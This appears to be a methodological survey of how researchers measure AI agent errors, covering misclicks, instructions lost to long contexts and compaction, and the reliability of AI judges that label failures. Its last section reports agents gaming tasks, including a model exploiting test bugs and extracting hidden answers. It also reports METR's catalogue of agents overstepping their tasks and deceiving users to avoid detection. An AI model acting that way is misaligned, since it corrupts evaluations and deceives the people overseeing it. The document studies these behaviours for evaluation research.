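Better pointing is therefore the best-supported explanation for the decline in misclicks, but it can't account for the whole rise in desktop scores. The 2024 agents had 15 steps per task and were given only their last three observations and actions, while Yuan and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps. A miss that used a fifth of a run in 2024 would take up very little of a 500-step run. Newer agents also have more knowledge of the software and can replace many clicks with code.

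None of these studies compares the misclick rates of successive models over complete runs in the same harness, so the size of the decline in actual use is unknown. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only single clicks on still images, but agents also have to drag, select ranges and scroll. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) found that a fairly small set of complex and varied interactions causes a disproportionate share of advanced models' failures.

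## Measuring lost context in long tasks

Forgotten instructions are even harder to count than misclicks because logs don't show when an instruction stopped affecting the agent's behavior. Studies also use "lost context" for three different problems, only one of which is caused by the model alone.

### Three ways to lose an instruction

Suppose a user starts a session by telling a coding agent not to change the test files, and 200 turns later the agent edits one.

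One possible cause is overflow, when the conversation outgrows the context window. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), a paper on managing agents' context, the session then either ends, as happened to Claude Sonnet 4 in some SWE-Bench Pro runs, or silently drops its oldest content. An agent that has lost its early messages may repeat tool calls to recover the results.

Another is compaction, in which the harness shortens the conversation before it overflows. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking such summaries, describes the usual steps: the agent pauses, a language model summarises the history, the summary replaces the history, and the agent continues. If the summary leaves out the rule about test files, the agent cannot know the rule existed. The harness decides when to compact and what to ask for in the summary, but the agent's own model usually writes it, so either or both can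 cause the omission.

The third possibility is that the agent edits the test even though the instruction is still in the window, word for word. Unless the agent chose to disregard the rule, this is a lapse by the model alone. Accuracy tends to fall as the context gets longer, even when all the relevant information is present, an effect researchers call context rot.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator can check the last request the harness sent to the model before the edit. If the request contains the instruction, neither overflow nor compaction removed it. If it doesn't, the investigator can find the last request that did and check whether the next one starts with a summary, which points to compaction, or lacks the oldest messages, which points to overflow. This takes a log of the full requests, because a transcript of the conversation can show the instruction long after the model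 stopped receiving it. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) kept such a log in *CTXAgent* and counted a compaction whenever the prompt shrank by more than 25% and by more than 10,000 tokens between consecutive requests.

### Longer context, same instructions

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) lengthened the context while keeping the task instructions fixed. They adapted 15 office and data tasks from an earlier benchmark and replaced the online services with local copies that they could fill with any amount of material. In one task, the agent collects final-exam dates from a course website and from emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. A generator lengthens the context by adding courses, announcements, emails and distractions.

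An environment's size is the number of tokens an agent would need to read, counted by running scripted tool calls and collecting that text. Each model has 75 runs at each of seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. A script checks the final state of the files and services. The last column below is interpolated from the published scores, including those for the two sizes that the table omits.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | Size at which the 8K score halves |
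|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% | about 92K |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% | about 148K |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% | about 96K |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% | about 70K |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% | about 50K |
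| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% | about 42K |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% | about 35K |

Some of this decline comes from overflow. When a conversation exceeded a model's window, the harness kept only the most recent tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's runs at 128K averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, partly because it repeated tool calls to recover what the harness had cut. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are better evidence that scores fall even when the conversation fits in the window. Their runs at 256K averaged 158,000 and 142,000 tokens, well within their limits, yet both models' scores dropped by more than two thirds from their 8K levels.

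Zeng and colleagues describe several failures that they rarely saw at short lengths, though they don't count them:

- In one task, the agent had to record test results in the format of an existing file without changing the column names. It wrote `A_conversion_pct` where the file had `A_conversion %`. The paper's text attributes this to the agent not inspecting the file, but the logged steps include a call to open it. If that call worked, the agent had both the rule and the names in its context, so this was probably a lapse.
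- An agent looking for certain products fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. It apparently believed that it had seen the whole catalogue, which makes this a mistake in Reason's terms.
- An agent read a vibration value of 1.61 for a machine and later entered it as 2.46 in its own code. This is a slip.

The models also explored a smaller share of the environment as it grew. GPT-5.2 read about 10,500 tokens of tool output at 8K, more than the whole environment, but only 125,000 at 256K, about half of it. MiniMax's average run shrank from 134,000 tokens to 82,000 when the environment doubled from 128K to 256K. An agent can process data with code instead of reading it all, but runs that shrink as the work grows suggest that the agent is giving up early. Failing to look something up is different from forgetting it, so the scores can't be used to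 measure lapses.

Tasks with longer contexts also involve more work. A bigger course website has more exams to copy, and one wrong row can fail the task, so even an agent that forgets nothing will fail more often, just as longer runs contain more faulty calls. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) has a design that could separate the effect of a longer context from the effect of more work. The agent performs the same number of operations over the same number of turns, but in one condition the harness carries the current state forward and shows only recent history, so only the length of the context differs.

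### Requirements that arrive one at a time

LOCA-bench gives all its instructions at the start, but users in real coding sessions often add and change requirements as they see the work, so the agent has more to forget. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks, with a second language model playing a terse senior developer who has the full requirements. This simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code after each revision and reveals one more requirement at a time. The final tests are the same as in the original tasks.

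Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at once and 26.7% when they arrived in stages. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its runs took almost four times as many steps.

To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 audit 287 of the roughly 600 failed runs. It could give each run any combination of five labels. About a third of all the labels were "forgotten requirement", which meant that the agent never implemented a requirement from an earlier turn. Another third were technical bugs. About 12% marked requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault of the test, not the agent.

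A third of the labels marked a forgotten requirement, so about a third of the audited runs contained one if the judge gave each run one label on average, or about two thirds if it gave two. The number of labels isn't published. Neither is a breakdown by model, so the audit can't show whether stronger models forget less. A separate AI scoring of the code found that GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 eventually addressed more than 90% of the stated goals on average, but a run can fail because of a single missing requirement.

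The label also covers errors other than forgetting. In one example involving the messaging library Kombu, the user asked the agent to notify a consumer whenever the system cancelled it, and later asked for a command to promote a different consumer. The agent wrote the command but left out the notification for the consumer that lost its place. It may have forgotten the earlier requirement or not realised that it applied to the new command.

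Compaction could also have removed some requirements. Most of the models ran in their developers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, which summarise long conversations. A requirement lost in a summary would leave the same gap in the final code as one the model overlooked.

### What the summaries leave out

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured this loss directly in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). They ran several models on long tasks in one open-source harness, OpenCode. One task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. To prevent cheating, the prompt forbids copying the original program or using the internet, and requires an original implementation. After a compaction, the agent still has these rules only if the summary restates them. The harness explicitly prompts for "constraints, or preferences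 that should persist" in the summary.

| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 of 3 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 of 3 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 of 3 | 0% |

The loss compounds because each summary builds on the one before. On average, 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. This affects the comparison between models, because a model that compacts more often contributes more late summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often at the lowest threshold. But both GPT models dropped more than one rule on average even at the first compaction, so repeated compaction doesn't explain the whole gap between them and Opus 4.6.

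The lost rules hardly affected the scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, probably because their progress was saved in files they could reread. The lost rules also can't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) compacts successful runs midway and checks whether the agent can still finish the task, so it would miss a forgotten rule that the agent can finish without.

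Compaction can also lose users' instructions. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The rule about test files is of the last type. They also cite an earlier study in which only about 17% of such side constraints survived, but that study used mostly open models and simulated compactions.

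Harnesses usually compact the context when the window is 90% to 95% full. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that by then the agent has worked for many steps among stale and erroneous text. Compacting at fixed intervals avoids this but can remove information in the middle of a subtask.

### Older and newer models at equal lengths

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled comparison across generations in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*. They generated histories of 50 conversations with a personal assistant, about 122,000 tokens in total, and planted facts in the first eight. One fact was the user's library membership number, and later conversations mentioned an uncle's and a cousin's numbers. Each model answered the same questions in several setups, including one where it received the entire history, one where it kept its own notes, and one where a "consolidating"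 memory repeatedly rewrote what it had stored to fit a size limit. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Full history, after 8 conversations | Full history, after 50 | Own notes, after 50 | Consolidating memory, after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 8% | 19% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 97% | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 79% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 94% | 87% | 2% |
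| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 97% | 92% | 8% |

With the full history, every model did well after eight conversations, and differences appeared only when the history was longer. The long history nearly fills GPT-4o mini's window of 128,000 tokens, so overflow may have contributed to its 8%, but GPT-5 nano has a much larger window and still missed two thirds of the facts. The rise from 32% to 94% within OpenAI's small models is therefore good evidence that lapses of recall have declined for histories of the same length. It doesn't show that agents now forget fewer instructions, because a question about a library number indicates what to look for, while an agent has to follow a rule about test files without a reminder.

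There was no such progress with the consolidating memory, and in one family the newer model did worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 30% of the facts from this memory and Haiku 5.5 lost 88%. With a summary-based memory, they lost 22% and 60%, respectively. When the models kept their own notes, however, Haiku 4.5 lost 17% and Haiku 5.5 lost 1%. A stronger model can evidently write better notes and still lose more facts when the harness makes it keep rewriting them.

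At greater lengths, Busch and colleagues found that seven current models answered nearly all questions about planted facts correctly, even when the harness never shortened the conversation and it grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens. They tested no older models, and the planted facts were simpler to use than the material in LOCA-bench, where scores had already halved by 150,000 tokens or less. Models now begin to fail at plain recall at much greater lengths than they once did. No comparison of older and newer models at equal lengths shows whether, or by how much, they have also improved at following rules and combining evidence in long contexts.

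Larger context windows complicate comparisons of agents in ordinary use. When Salle and colleagues raised the compaction threshold from 160,000 tokens to 380,000, Opus 4.6's compactions fell from 4.9 per run to 0.7. Fan and colleagues likewise saw far fewer overflows with a larger window. A newer model with a larger window will lose fewer instructions even if its memory and summaries are no better, as long as tasks stay the same length. But tasks are getting longer. On two of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, an average run already produces several hundred thousand tokens.

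## Sorting failures with human and AI judges

A program can count rejected calls, but telling whether an agent forgot a requirement or misunderstood it requires reading the run. Researchers usually give most of this reading to an AI judge and check a few of its labels themselves. Several figures about execution errors come from this procedure, including the 23.4% of SWE-agent's failures that GPT-4o attributed to loops of failing edits. How reliable such a figure is depends largely on choices the researchers made before the judge read any runs.

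### The labeling procedure

Yang and colleagues describe their version for SWE-agent step by step:

1. They took the 248 unsolved runs from the 300-task subset.
2. They wrote nine categories, based on how the agent had behaved. Examples are "Failed to Find Relevant File", "Incorrect Implementation" and "Failed Edit Recovery".
3. They labeled 15 of the runs by hand.
4. They gave GPT-4o the categories, the trajectory, the agent's patch and the correct patch, and had it choose a category.
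5. They compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on the 15 runs and found that 87% matched.
6. They used GPT-4o's labels to calculate the published percentages.

Other researchers make different choices at almost every step, and each choice affects the percentages.

Yang and colleagues sampled only failed runs, which is enough to calculate what share of failures each type accounts for. But an error that is common in failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labeled 310 runs by three models on ITBench, where agents diagnose faults in IT systems. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained "step repetition", which is on their list of failures. Repetition is often sensible when diagnosing faults, since an agent may check the same metric several times to see whether a service has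 stabilized. A reader who saw only the failed runs could easily have blamed repetition for Kimi-K2's poor results.

Sampling also gets harder as models improve. If a model fails 20 of 100 tasks and slips cause 2% of those failures, the evaluator will probably find no slips. She needs a larger benchmark or many attempts at each task.

The list of categories can come from earlier work or from the runs themselves. Sebin and colleagues used an existing list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Its developers built it from an analysis of 150 runs, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems.

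Some of MAST's developers now argue that no list written in advance can cover the failures specific to one system's tools and field. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, which uses language models to read a system's runs and draft failure categories from them. Four AI annotators then apply the draft to batches of five more runs. If they disagree too much, the method merges, adds or redefines categories and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues made lists for six fields, and on average two lists shared only 14% of their combined categories.

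Failure categories tailored to one agent help a developer fix that agent, but they make it harder to compare model generations. A list drawn from the older model's runs will differ from one drawn from the newer model's, so a category can disappear even if the newer model makes that error just as often. The comparison needs a single list, preferably drawn from runs of both models.

GPT-4o, as the judge, had to choose one category per run, whereas Sebin and colleagues allowed several and found an average of 2.6 failure modes in each failed run by Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for gpt-oss-120b. A single label per run would have left out about 62% of the failure modes they found for Gemini and 81% of those for gpt-oss-120b. If older models also tend to fail in more ways at once, a one-label count probably misses more of their execution errors than of newer models', which makes the decline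 look smaller than it was.

Giving each run several labels avoids that problem but doesn't show which error mattered. Some researchers, including Fan and colleagues, therefore look for the first error, while others look for the one that decided the outcome. The first error is easier to find, but the agent may have recovered from it. To find the decisive one, a judge has to know what would have happened without it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) explains that a proper test would restore the agent and its environment to the moment of the error, correct it, and let the agent continue. The team could not afford this. Comparing successful and failed runs is cheaper but can give confusing results. Sebin and colleagues call "incorrect verification" the strongest predictor of failure, yet they also list it among the errors that agents can recover from.

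Finally, researchers decide how much of the run to show the judge. Deng and colleagues used only the last 20 turns. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave its judges only the system's final response and the correct answer. The judges disagreed about the detailed causes of failure even with identical definitions, which is unsurprising because a final response contains little evidence of why a run failed.

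A judge that reads the whole run can still label its errors badly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested models by having them label whole debates between agents directly. The models sometimes identified broad categories but struggled with detailed ones, especially when they had to tie an error to a particular turn or decide whether a later turn had repaired it. A judge has to make that last decision to recognise a recovered error. The paper's own procedure collects passages of evidence from the run and uses them to assign the labels.

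### What the reliability figures measure

Most researchers report how often the judge agrees with somebody. Raw agreement, the share of runs on which two raters choose the same label, can be misleading when one label dominates. Two raters who both write "not a slip" almost every time will agree almost every time, even if they never agree on which runs contain slips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

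κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of the two raters used each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

The published figures answer quite different questions.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
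|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 87% | How often GPT-4o chose the same category as the researchers, on 15 runs |
| MAST's developers | κ = 0.88 | Agreement among human experts |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 87%, 94% and 100% | The share of the judge's flags that people confirmed, for three questions on 49, 36 and 31 runs |
| Kapoor and colleagues | κ = 0.82 | Agreement between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for one question |
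| Cemri and colleagues | κ of at least 0.75 | Agreement among four AI annotators, required before AdaMAST accepts a list |
| Cemri and colleagues | κ = 0.68 | Agreement between AI annotators and human experts on broad areas of failure |

The 87% for SWE-agent is the only one of these figures that compares a judge's choice of a single category with a person's. It comes from 13 matches in 15 runs, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 98%. If the sample resembled the rest of the failures, it contained only three or four loops of failing edits, the category that matters most here. That is too few to show much about how well GPT-4o recognised them.

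MAST's agreement score of 0.88 shows that experts can apply the list consistently, but not that a language model can. Experts don't always agree so well, either. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how agents coordinate, four expert annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.398 on whether agents had properly established the information they relied on. When people disagree this much, a judge that matches one of them may contradict another, so its score against a single annotator means little.

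Agreement between AI judges is even weaker evidence, because the judges can make the same errors. Cemri and colleagues say that meeting their 0.75 threshold shows that annotators can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct. They also revise the list of categories until the annotators agree. If the annotators kept confusing slips with mistakes, merging the two categories would raise the kappa, but the list would then be useless for tracking slips.

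A separate test of correctness used 117 runs from a dataset called TRAIL, which four software engineers had labeled using a hand-made list of 20 categories. A panel of AI annotators matched the engineers with a kappa of 0.52 when it used the hand-made list and 0.68 when it used AdaMAST's. The higher agreement with AdaMAST's list is surprising because the engineers had worked with the hand-made one, and it supports drawing categories from the data. A panel of four copies of GPT-5.4 reached 0.63, lower than a panel that mixed model families. All three figures are for broad areas of failure, but counting malformed calls or failed edits requires finer categories.

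### Tool-call failures in successful runs

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to test many agents through a common system. They had GPT-5 read the logs of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks and flag six kinds of behaviour separately, so one run could receive several flags. The benchmarks cover web research (AssistantBench), scientific programming (SciCode) and reproducing the results of published papers (CORE-Bench). The table shows how often the judge flagged a tool failure.

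| Benchmark | What counted as a tool failure | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | The same navigation step fails at least twice in a row and the agent doesn't adapt | 32.1% | 24.5% |
| SciCode | Any error in a tool call | 97.7% | 100% |
| CORE-Bench | The agent fails to use a provided tool properly, unless the environment is to blame | 89.7% | 83.9% |

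Kapoor and colleagues conclude that agents on SciCode and CORE-Bench almost never finished a run without a tool-call failure, even when they succeeded. That is slightly too strong for CORE-Bench, where about one successful run in six had no flagged failure. Kapoor and colleagues also used a generous definition of success for SciCode, counting a run as successful if it passed any subtask, because the agents solved fewer than 10% of the full tasks.

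Even so, tool failures were routine for 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and they did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. In SciCode, nearly all failed runs contained a tool failure, but successful runs had them too, so an evaluator who read only the failed runs might mistake tool failures for the main cause.

Many of these failures may not have been due to carelessness. In one SciCode example, an agent tried to import part of a software library when the harness allowed only the main package. An agent may well have no way to learn of such a restriction except by running into it.

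The flags are less certain than the three precision figures suggest. Kapoor and colleagues checked whether flags were right for three questions, none of which concerned tool use. They write that one check was on SciCode, but the published results list TAU-bench, an airline customer-service test, instead. They checked only flagged runs, because missed errors are much harder to find in long transcripts, so it is unknown how many errors the judge missed. The table also pools all the models, so it can't show whether the newer ones made fewer tool errors.

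### When the task is at fault

A judge that must choose among an agent's possible errors will find one even if the agent did nothing wrong. Yang and colleagues' nine categories have no place for a faulty test except "Other". In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often the task was to blame. In their benchmark, an agent builds a complete program from a written specification and must pass every hidden test. For each failure, the judge, Claude Opus 5, examined the specification, the test, the error message and the agent's code, and blamed either the code or the task.

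The audit covered 744 attempts by four models. The judge attributed at least one failed test to the task in 29 of them (3.9%). Removing those failures would have turned 16 attempts into successes, while the other 13 also failed tests through the agent's own errors. Roughly half of all attempts failed, so the task decided the outcome in about 4% of the failures. Researchers can rarely separate errors that occurred from errors that decided the outcome this easily. Here they could drop a test from the score without rerunning the agent.

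The 3.9% figure is the judge's finding and doesn't measure how reliable the judge is. Ding and colleagues warn that the judge may blame the task even when the tested behaviour follows from requirements scattered across the specification. It could also miss real defects. The researchers had already repaired the tasks with the help of similar AI audits, so any remaining defects are likely to be ones that such audits overlook.

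Other benchmarks may be much worse. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 789 SWE-Bench Pro runs in which the hidden tests rejected patches judged reasonable in 24.0% of cases. If that is right, some of the failures that GPT-5 sorted into categories such as syntax errors and tool use for Deng and colleagues may have been correct solutions.

Faulty tasks also account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 3 tasks in 100 are impossible to pass, they make up about 4% of the failures of a model that fails 80 tasks and 15% of the failures of a model that fails 20. Unless the judge can attribute a failure to the task, it has to misclassify a growing share of failures.

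### How a judge's errors distort a trend

Ordinary labeling errors have a similar effect, and it is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the true share of failures caused by slips, *q* the fraction of those slips that the judge catches, and *f* the fraction of other failures that it wrongly labels as slips. The measured share is then

*m* = *q* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a judge catches 90% of execution errors and mislabels 5% of other failures as such, and the true share of failures that are execution errors falls from 20% for an older model to 2% for a newer one.

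| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| True share of slips | 20% | 2% |
| Slips that the judge labels as slips | 18% | 1.8% |
| Other failures that it labels as slips | 4% | 4.9% |
| Measured share of slips | 22% | 6.7% |
| Share of "slip" labels that are correct | 82% | 27% |
| Raw agreement with the truth | 94% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The true share falls tenfold, but the measured share falls only to about a third of its starting value. This judge will never measure less than 5%, however rare slips become. An evaluator could see the measured share level off and conclude that slips are hard to eliminate, when most of the remaining measured slips are the judge's errors.

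The judge is the same in both columns. Raw agreement is slightly higher for the newer model, but kappa is half as large, and nearly three quarters of its "slip" labels are wrong. An agreement figure measured on an older model's failures therefore doesn't apply to a newer model's, even with the same judge, prompt and categories.

If *q* and *f* are known, the evaluator can reverse the formula:

*s* = (*m* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*)

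For the newer model this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on *f*, and 15 hand-labeled runs are far too few to estimate it. Even if the evaluator uses 100 hand-labeled failures that were not slips, and the judge mislabels 5 of them, the 95% interval for *f* runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected share could then be anywhere from zero to almost 6%.

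Having people read the flagged runs works better. Suppose each model has 1,000 failures, and the judge flags 220 of the older model's and 67 of the newer one's as execution errors. People who read all 287 would confirm 180 and 18, which matches the true tenfold fall. The judge missed 20 errors by the older model and 2 by the newer one, but the ratio is unaffected because it missed a tenth of each model's errors. Kapoor and colleagues' precision check applied this kind of reading to a sample. To support a trend, an evaluator would have to repeat the check separately for each model.

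This remedy fails if the judge catches a smaller fraction of the newer model's slips, which is plausible when newer agents produce longer runs. If the true share stays at 20% but the judge now catches only half of the slips, the measured share falls from 22% to 14% without any real improvement. To rule this out, people would also have to read some runs that the judge did not flag, including some of the longest.

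### The same name for different errors

Even careful labels from two studies may not be comparable. In research on graphical interfaces, a "grounding" error is a misplaced click, but in *The Collaboration Tax* the label covers agents that state wrong counts or rely on assumptions without checking them. "Tool use" had a different definition on each of HAL's three benchmarks, and Deng and colleagues applied it only to runs that submitted no patch. Tool-use errors appeared in 32% of failed runs on AssistantBench and 98% on SciCode, but much of that gap probably comes from the definitions, since AssistantBench's requires repeated failures and SciCode's only a single error.

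MAST's categories also mix slips with other errors. Sebin and colleagues use "disobey task specification" both for agents that break a tool's required format and for agents that don't follow instructions in order. The first resembles a malformed call, while the second could be a lapse, a mistake or a deliberate choice. A fall in this category would not show which kind of failure had become rarer.

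The closest match to a slip in their results is "reasoning–action mismatch", in which the agent describes a correct step and then issues an unrelated or redundant command. They found it in 92% of Kimi-K2's failed runs, 94% of gpt-oss-120b's runs and 31% of Gemini 3 Flash's. MAST puts it in the group for misalignment between agents, although a single agent can make this error, so a reader who looked only at the names of the three groups would miss it. The category is also broader than a slip, because a redundant command may be a deliberate second check.

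Grouping failures more broadly helps only a little. When Cemri and colleagues mapped AdaMAST's lists for six fields onto a common set of failure families, the average overlap rose from 14% to 50%. A safer way to compare a 2024 study with one from 2026 is to relabel the runs from both with the same list and the same judge, and to have people check the results for each model. That requires the original logs. Kapoor and colleagues published theirs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so later researchers could use them as a baseline for 2025 models.

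## Telling a slip from a deliberate deviation

Most of the lists judges use to classify failures have no category for an agent that knowingly departed from an instruction. SWE-agent's nine categories and WildToolBench's labels don't include one, and MAST's "disobey task specification" covers both agents that forgot an instruction and agents that chose to ignore it. If an agent in one of these studies deliberately ignored a rule, the published figures probably include its run among the errors.

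Many of these studies also examine only failed runs. An agent that finds the expected answer in a hidden file and submits it will pass the tests, so the judge never reads its run. These studies therefore count slips that make an agent fail but miss deviations that help it pass.

### Shortcuts that score as successes

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its standard harness, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

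The time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An evaluator can count cheating runs as failures, count them as successes, or leave them out, and METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The other two methods would distort a study of failures. Runs counted as successes disappear from the study, and if they are counted as failures, a judge without a suitable category has to label them wrong solutions or tool errors.

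METR also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a comparison of cheating rates between generations needs identical wording. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

SWE-Bench Pro has a similar problem, although it is less clear that the agents did anything wrong. The public task files still contain later project history, which often includes the fix, and an agent can display it with an ordinary command. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 commercial models on the original tasks and on cleaned copies without the later history. They also counted the tasks that each model solved after displaying the exact change that fixed the bug. The table shows eight of the models.

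| Model | Solved, original tasks | Solved, cleaned tasks | Difference in points | Solved after displaying the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3% | 44.1% | 0.2 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 55.9% | 0.6 | 0.0% |
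| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 | 0.2% |

In the Claude and GPT lines, the newest model benefited most from the leak. Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by almost three points on the original tasks but trails it by three on the cleaned ones. Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points when the later history was removed, the most of any commercial model, while the open model Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4.

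Gupta and colleagues counted only solved tasks in the last column, so a study of failed runs would have missed all of those cases. About one in twelve of Opus 4.6's successes on the original tasks came after the agent had displayed the fix. The true share may be higher, since an agent can also learn the fix from a later release or a neighbouring change.

These agents may not have broken any rule. The prompt told them to explore the project and did not forbid them to read its history, which programmers do all the time. When Gupta and colleagues added an instruction to inspect the history before editing, Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. An agent that displays the fix under that prompt is following instructions. The same command could be a deliberate shortcut in one run and a harmless habit in another, and the count includes both.

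### Two collections that include overstepping

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR adds cases as it finds them, and one version lists 44. In 25 of these, the agent both knowingly went beyond the scope of its task and used some deception to avoid detection. In 5, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

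METR sorts each incident into one of four tiers for overreach and one of four for deception, according to how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then places the incident within its tier. In seven of the incidents, Opus 4.7 is grading its own conduct.

The catalogue can't show whether deliberate deviations are becoming more common, because METR did not draw the cases at random:

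- 18 come from METR's own capability tests. METR found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and kept the most interesting after a quick review.
- 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models: 13 about Claude Mythos Preview, 7 about Opus 4.7 and 1 about Opus 4.6.
- 3 come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously.

The catalogue lists thirteen incidents for one model and one for another, which could reflect worse behaviour, heavier use or more thorough reporting. It has no count of runs from which to calculate a rate. METR also cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The catalogue does show that deliberate deviations happen in ordinary use, since METR excluded tests designed to provoke them and believes that most of the public cases occurred during real work.

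*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models audit agents, and its labels cover both slips and overstepped authority. The benchmark has 596 trajectories with an average of 24 steps, and each faulty step carries one of twelve labels. "Invalid tool call" covers missing or malformed arguments and tools that don't exist. "Explicit violation" covers actions the user has clearly ruled out, such as sending an email after the user said not to send it yet. Annotators work through a fixed series of questions, starting with whether the user authorised the action and then whether the system could support it, so an unauthorised payment with a malformed date would count as a breach of authority.

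Wang and colleagues tell annotators to label the direct mechanism of the error, so an agent that sends the forbidden email gets the same label whether it forgot the instruction, misread it or chose to ignore it. They made 536 of the 596 trajectories synthetically. For the faulty ones, they had a model insert one to three bad steps into a safe run and rewrite the rest to match, so those errors don't reflect any agent's decision to break a rule. They also left out ordinary errors without serious consequences, so the mix of labels can't be used to estimate how often agents slip or overstep.

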